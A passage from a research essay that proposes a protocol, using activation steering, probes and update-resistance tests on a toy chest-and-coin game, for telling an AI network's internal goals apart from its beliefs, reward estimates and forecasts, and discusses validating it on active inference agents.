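As in the taxi example, the choice can't identify the state by itself. Suppose the network picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(value). The chest is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the coin is worth 1, so the network opens the chest 55 per cent of the time. This rises to 69 per cent if steering makes a star worth three coins to the network instead of two, or raises its forecast from 0.6 to 0.9, because the chest is worth 1.8 either way. Steering a belief can affect behaviour in real models. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that steering large models along directions that separate true from false statements reliably changes what they do.

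Varying the odds makes choices more informative. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses this approach on language models steered towards emotions such as fear, fitting one curve for how they value gains and another for how they weigh probabilities. If the chest in the chest game contains a star 95 per cent of the time, a stronger desire for stars would raise the chest's value from 1.9 to 2.85, but the same optimism as before, measured in log-odds, would raise it only to 1.98. With a 20 per cent chance, the desire would raise the value from 0.4 to 0.6 and the optimism would raise it to 1.2.

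If the network is a language model, the investigator can read its forecasts from the probabilities it gives to the game's next message. A network that controls a robot may produce no such message. For this case, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a probe that takes the network's activity and a planned series of movements, and predicts the value of a physical quantity after those movements. Like other powerful probes, this one might compute a forecast that the network itself doesn't have.

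A second route avoids probes by querying the agent from outside. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that such queries are enough to approximately reconstruct the world model of a general and nearly optimal agent. But an agent with badly biased forecasts may not be nearly optimal, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

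### What each kind of state should do

The table shows how five kinds of state should respond. It leaves out whether the network chooses to open the chest, because steering up any of the five could make it do so more often.

| Candidate | Chest forecast when steered up | Wheel forecast when steered up | After records with few stars | After stars stop counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal of getting stars | No change | No change | Persists | Persists |
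| Optimistic belief about stars | Rises | Rises | Weakens at the expected rate | May weaken |
| Stubborn belief about stars | Rises | Rises | Weakens too little | May weaken |
| Estimate of the reward from the chest | No change | No change | Weakens | Weakens |
| Accurate forecast of success with the chest | Rises | No change | Weakens at the expected rate | No change |

Steering makes even an accurate forecast wrong. So if steering along a direction changes a forecast, that shows the direction carries a forecast, but not that the forecast was biased. The investigator has to measure bias before steering, when an optimistic belief should already show it and an accurate forecast should not.

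The next table shows which test can separate each pair.

| | Optimistic belief | Stubborn belief | Reward estimate | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final goal** | Either | Controllability | Update resistance | Either |
| **Optimistic belief** | | Update resistance | Controllability | Controllability |
| **Stubborn belief** | | | Either | Either |
| **Reward estimate** | | | | Neither, if only success pays |

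One test is enough to tell most pairs apart. But an investigator who doesn't know which of the five to expect needs both, because a final goal looks like a stubborn belief on the update-resistance test alone and like a reward estimate on the controllability test alone.

### Why the reward estimate is hard to classify

A reward estimate guides action without changing forecasts, as a goal does, and it responds to evidence, as a belief does. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small groups of "value neurons" that carry such estimates, and other neurons that respond to the difference between expected and actual reward. The paper also uses the value neurons to measure a model's confidence. This makes sense if a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because its expected reward is then its probability of success. In such a task, neither test can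 tell a reward estimate from a forecast.

The investigator can distinguish a forecast from a reward estimate by changing both the chance of a star in the chest and the value of a star. If the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the value doubles from two coins to four, the forecast should halve, but the reward estimate should stay at 1.2 coins.

An investigator can't tell a reward estimate from a final goal just by watching how often the network opens the chest. Suppose the network learns from the records that only 20 per cent of chests contain a star. The chest is now worth 0.4 coins, so the network opens it only 35 per cent of the time, whether or not it still wants stars as much as before. To test whether it does, the investigator could offer to sell it a guaranteed star. If it wants stars as much as before, it should still be willing to pay up to two coins.

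An instrumental goal is even harder to distinguish from a belief. If the network pursues stars only because they add to its score, its estimate of what a star will earn may be the same thing as its goal of getting stars. Both would guide its choices, have no effect on its forecasts, and disappear when stars stopped counting toward the score, so neither test would separate them.

### Trying the protocol on agents with known goals

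Researchers could measure how often the protocol gives the right answer by trying it on agents they had built themselves. Active inference agents are suitable because their beliefs and preferences are in known places, as Wilson and colleagues explain. The grid world of Torresan and colleagues would be a good starting point, since its code is public.

Their agents start in the top-left corner of a three-by-three grid and have four moves to reach the bottom-right corner. They always know where they are but have to learn where each move leads, so table A is fixed and table B changes. They compare up to 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which reach the goal.

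The researchers varied whether the agents' preferences were hard or soft and whether they used goal shaping. Hard preferences give nearly all the probability to one square, while soft preferences spread it over several squares according to their distance from the goal. With goal shaping, the preferred square changes at every step and marks out a route. Without it, the agent prefers the final square throughout. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

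With hard preferences and goal shaping, every agent reached the goal from the eighth episode onwards. With soft preferences and goal shaping, agents took longer to learn and some still failed occasionally. Without goal shaping, at least 60 per cent of agents reached the goal in most episodes, although success dropped sharply at around episode 50 before recovering. Soft preferences worked slightly better than hard ones in this case.

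The drop happened because the agents score plans largely by "risk", the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's predicted distribution over squares and its preferred one. Lower risk is better. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent without goal shaping gives the goal square a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A step that certainly ends in one of the other squares has a risk of 4.61. A plan that reaches the goal on the fourth move has three such steps and a final step with almost no risk, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has hardly ever tried a plan, it may give all nine squares the same probability at every step. Each step then has a risk of only 1.91, for a total of 7.6, so the unfamiliar plan scores better on risk than the one that reaches the goal.

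For an untried plan, such an agent's forecast assigns the goal square a probability of 1/9, the same as every square the agent doesn't want. If an investigator compared only the goal square's probability with the truth, the agent's ignorance would look like optimism.

This grid would need two changes before it could test the protocol. Every move in it has a certain result, so the researchers would have to make some moves slip. They would also need an event that the agent cares about and can't influence, such as a lamp that comes on after half the episodes. They could then build all five candidates into agents:

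- The final goal is the preference prior.
- The optimistic belief is a bias in B, which overstates how often good moves work and how often the lamp comes on. A bias in A could instead make the agent see the lamp as lit when it isn't.
- The stubborn belief is the same bias in an agent that gives new observations a tenth of their proper weight.
- The reward estimate is the score for each plan's risk, with its sign reversed.
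- The forecast of success is the predicted probability of finishing in the goal square.

Preferences would be easier to distinguish from forecasts in some of the four preference settings than in others. An agent with hard preferences and goal shaping soon expects to be in exactly the square it prefers at every step, so a probe that found this square could be reading either the preference or the forecast. Without goal shaping, the preference and the forecast differ until the last step.

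Researchers would next train neural networks to imitate these agents. A network that copied only their moves might contain no forecasts, so it should also learn to report what the agent expects after each possible move. The training would need to be varied, because a network that saw only one grid and one goal could memorise four moves. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that agents can perform well under uncertainty only if they have world models and memory that works like belief, and that tasks which fall into separate blocks force some separation inside the agent. Training on many combinations of layouts and goals should therefore make the network more likely to represent goals and beliefs separately.

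A second team would then apply the protocol and classify the states without knowing how each agent worked. If it classified 45 out of 50 networks correctly, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy would run from about 78 to 97 per cent. Guessing among the five candidates would be right 20 per cent of the time.

Even this score would be open to doubt, because a network can copy a biased agent's behaviour without storing the bias in the same way. The second team could then be right about the network and still lose a mark. One solution is to build some networks with separate parts for beliefs and desires. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes such a network, which uses observations of an agent to predict where it will go. When the researchers edited the belief part to represent the agent's actual destination as closed, the predicted probability of going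 there fell by 1.5 percentage points, or 2.4 points for agents that were new to the network. The 1.5-point fall was only borderline significant once they allowed for clustering in the data. So edits can have small effects even when researchers know where to make them.

### How the verdict could be wrong

Steering often changes more than the investigator intends. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards or away from dozens of behaviours and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested showed a side effect. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. If steering a goal also made a network sound more confident, its forecasts would rise and the goal would look like an optimistic belief.

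Checking that the goal direction points away from known belief directions isn't enough, because the similarity between two directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in steering's side effects, or 23 per cent with the best of several refinements. Two traits could even have opposite effects on each other. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

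A better check is to ask for forecasts of something unrelated to the network's goals, such as whether the wheel will stop on an even number. If those forecasts also rise, the steering has changed more than the network's expectations about stars. The investigator should also ask for the probability of *not* getting a star, in case steering raises every probability the network gives.

Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters gave text steered towards joy an average of 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, but text steered towards anger only 2.43. Ong and colleagues therefore first found the range of strengths at which each direction kept the text coherent, and measured effects only within that range.

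Steering can also leave behaviour unchanged even when the network does represent the state. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read a model's estimate of its audience's expertise, but steering along the same direction did not change the model's behaviour. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), later layers often restored the original belief when researchers changed it in the first half of a network, but changes in the second half tended to last. An investigator should therefore try several layers and check that the edit survives, because the protocol produces no result if it doesn't.

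The effects of a successful edit can outlast the steering. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two meaningless "zones" and steered them towards good or bad feelings in one zone. They then switched the steering off and let the models choose a zone. In five of the seven models, the earlier steering clearly affected the choice even when the text was identical, because the models' stored activity for that text still differed. The protocol therefore tests update resistance in a fresh game. If the investigator has to keep the earlier text, running it through the network again without steering clears the stored activity, but any changes the steering made to the wording remain.

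Berg and Kaiser's steering changed a model's predictions about a third person, who had never visited either zone, as much as it changed the model's own choice. They infer that the model treated the feeling as a property of the zone. That makes the feeling closer to a belief about the zone than to a preference of the model's own. In the chest game, the investigator could similarly ask the network what a stranger would choose. Strengthening the network's own desire for stars shouldn't change the answer.

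Steering may also interfere with the action-fixed forecast. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 normally disowned words that researchers had placed in its reply, but claimed them as intentional if the researchers had also injected a related concept into its earlier activity. A network steered towards opening chests might likewise treat a randomly chosen action as its own decision, and take it as evidence that the chest looked promising. The investigator can ask the network who made the choice and discard trials where it answers wrongly.

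### Goals from the prompt and evidence the network rejects

A language model may pursue stars only because its instructions told it to collect them. The internal state behind this behavior would persist when the model saw records with few stars, and it would not affect the model's forecasts, so the protocol would classify it as a final goal. The investigator can check for this by removing the instruction or replacing it with the opposite one. If the state disappears, it came from the prompt. It may still be a goal during that game, but it is weak evidence of what training has put into the network. This problem does not arise in networks that learned the game through rewards, with no written instructions.

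A network may also ignore evidence because it doesn't believe the evidence is true. Li and colleagues checked that each model could say whether the wind had added or subtracted points. This rules out a model that failed to read the message, but not one that repeats the message without believing it. To measure the network's trust in the source, the investigator can add neutral facts to the same records, such as how often the wheel stopped on an even number, and see whether the network accepts them. Some doubt remains, because a network could reasonably trust a source on one subject but not another.

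Evidence can change what a probe measures. Li and colleagues found their direction in games with an announcement, then used it in games without one. It kept only 24 to 55 per cent of its accuracy above chance, although both versions gave the score change in the same words afterwards. So if the reading along a direction falls after the network sees new records, the network may be representing the state differently in the new context, and the state itself may be as strong as before. The investigator can look for the direction again after each batch of evidence and check whether the network's choices and forecasts have changed too.

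### When the answer is "neither"

The protocol assumes that a network keeps its goals and beliefs in separate states, but some networks don't. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the preference prior itself as biasing the agent's model of its environment, so that moving into a preferred state seems less surprising. The deliberately optimistic world models of Eysenbach and colleagues work similarly. In such a network, the same state makes the agent both pursue stars and expect them.

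A combined state of this kind would respond to evidence in a recognisable way. Suppose that wanting stars multiplies the odds of every star by six, so the network forecasts 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.6. The tilt is ln 6, or 1.79. A long series of records then shows that the true chance is 0.2. An ordinary optimistic belief would fall to about 0.2, and its tilt would disappear. A completely stubborn belief would stay at 0.9, so its tilt would double to 3.58. The combined state would fall to 0.6, and its tilt would remain 1.79.

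A learner that learns faster from good results than from bad ones can also have a constant tilt, as the earlier calculation with unequal learning rates showed. To distinguish this learner from the combined state, the investigator can announce that stars no longer count. In the combined state, the forecast should drop to 0.2 immediately, while the uneven learner would need to see more results before its forecast changed.

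The investigator should also look for an edit that changes the network's choices but not its forecasts, or its forecasts but not its choices. If every edit changes both, this supports a verdict of "neither", though a better search might still find two separate directions.

Some agents fall between the categories even though their parts are separate. Hyland and Albarracin extend the preferences in table C to cover the agent's own beliefs, so that an agent can prefer to *believe* that stars are common. Steering to strengthen this preference might change nothing at first, but it would bias how the agent interpreted the next batch of records. An investigator who steered only before showing the agent those records would miss the effect. The most accurate description of this preference is a goal about a belief.

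An investigator could also mistake a habit for a final goal. A network that has learned to press the left button whenever it sees a chest may neither forecast stars nor want them. Steering the habit would change the network's choices but not its forecasts, and records with few stars wouldn't weaken the habit, which are the same results a final goal would give. To distinguish the two, the investigator could swap the buttons and tell the network. A network that wanted stars should then press the other button, while one with the habit would keep pressing the left.

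*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that goals have any recognisable form inside networks. Its experiment trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. The paper argues that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. But these networks only sorted points into two groups, and the classifier was given their weights, not their activations. Steering also doesn't require different networks to store a goal in the same way, because an investigator can look for a new direction in each one.

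The validation agents should therefore include some with combined states and some with only habits, and the team that classifies them should be free to answer "neither". The team should record failed measurements separately. Otherwise, it could score well on these agents without recognising them, by answering "neither" whenever a result was confusing.
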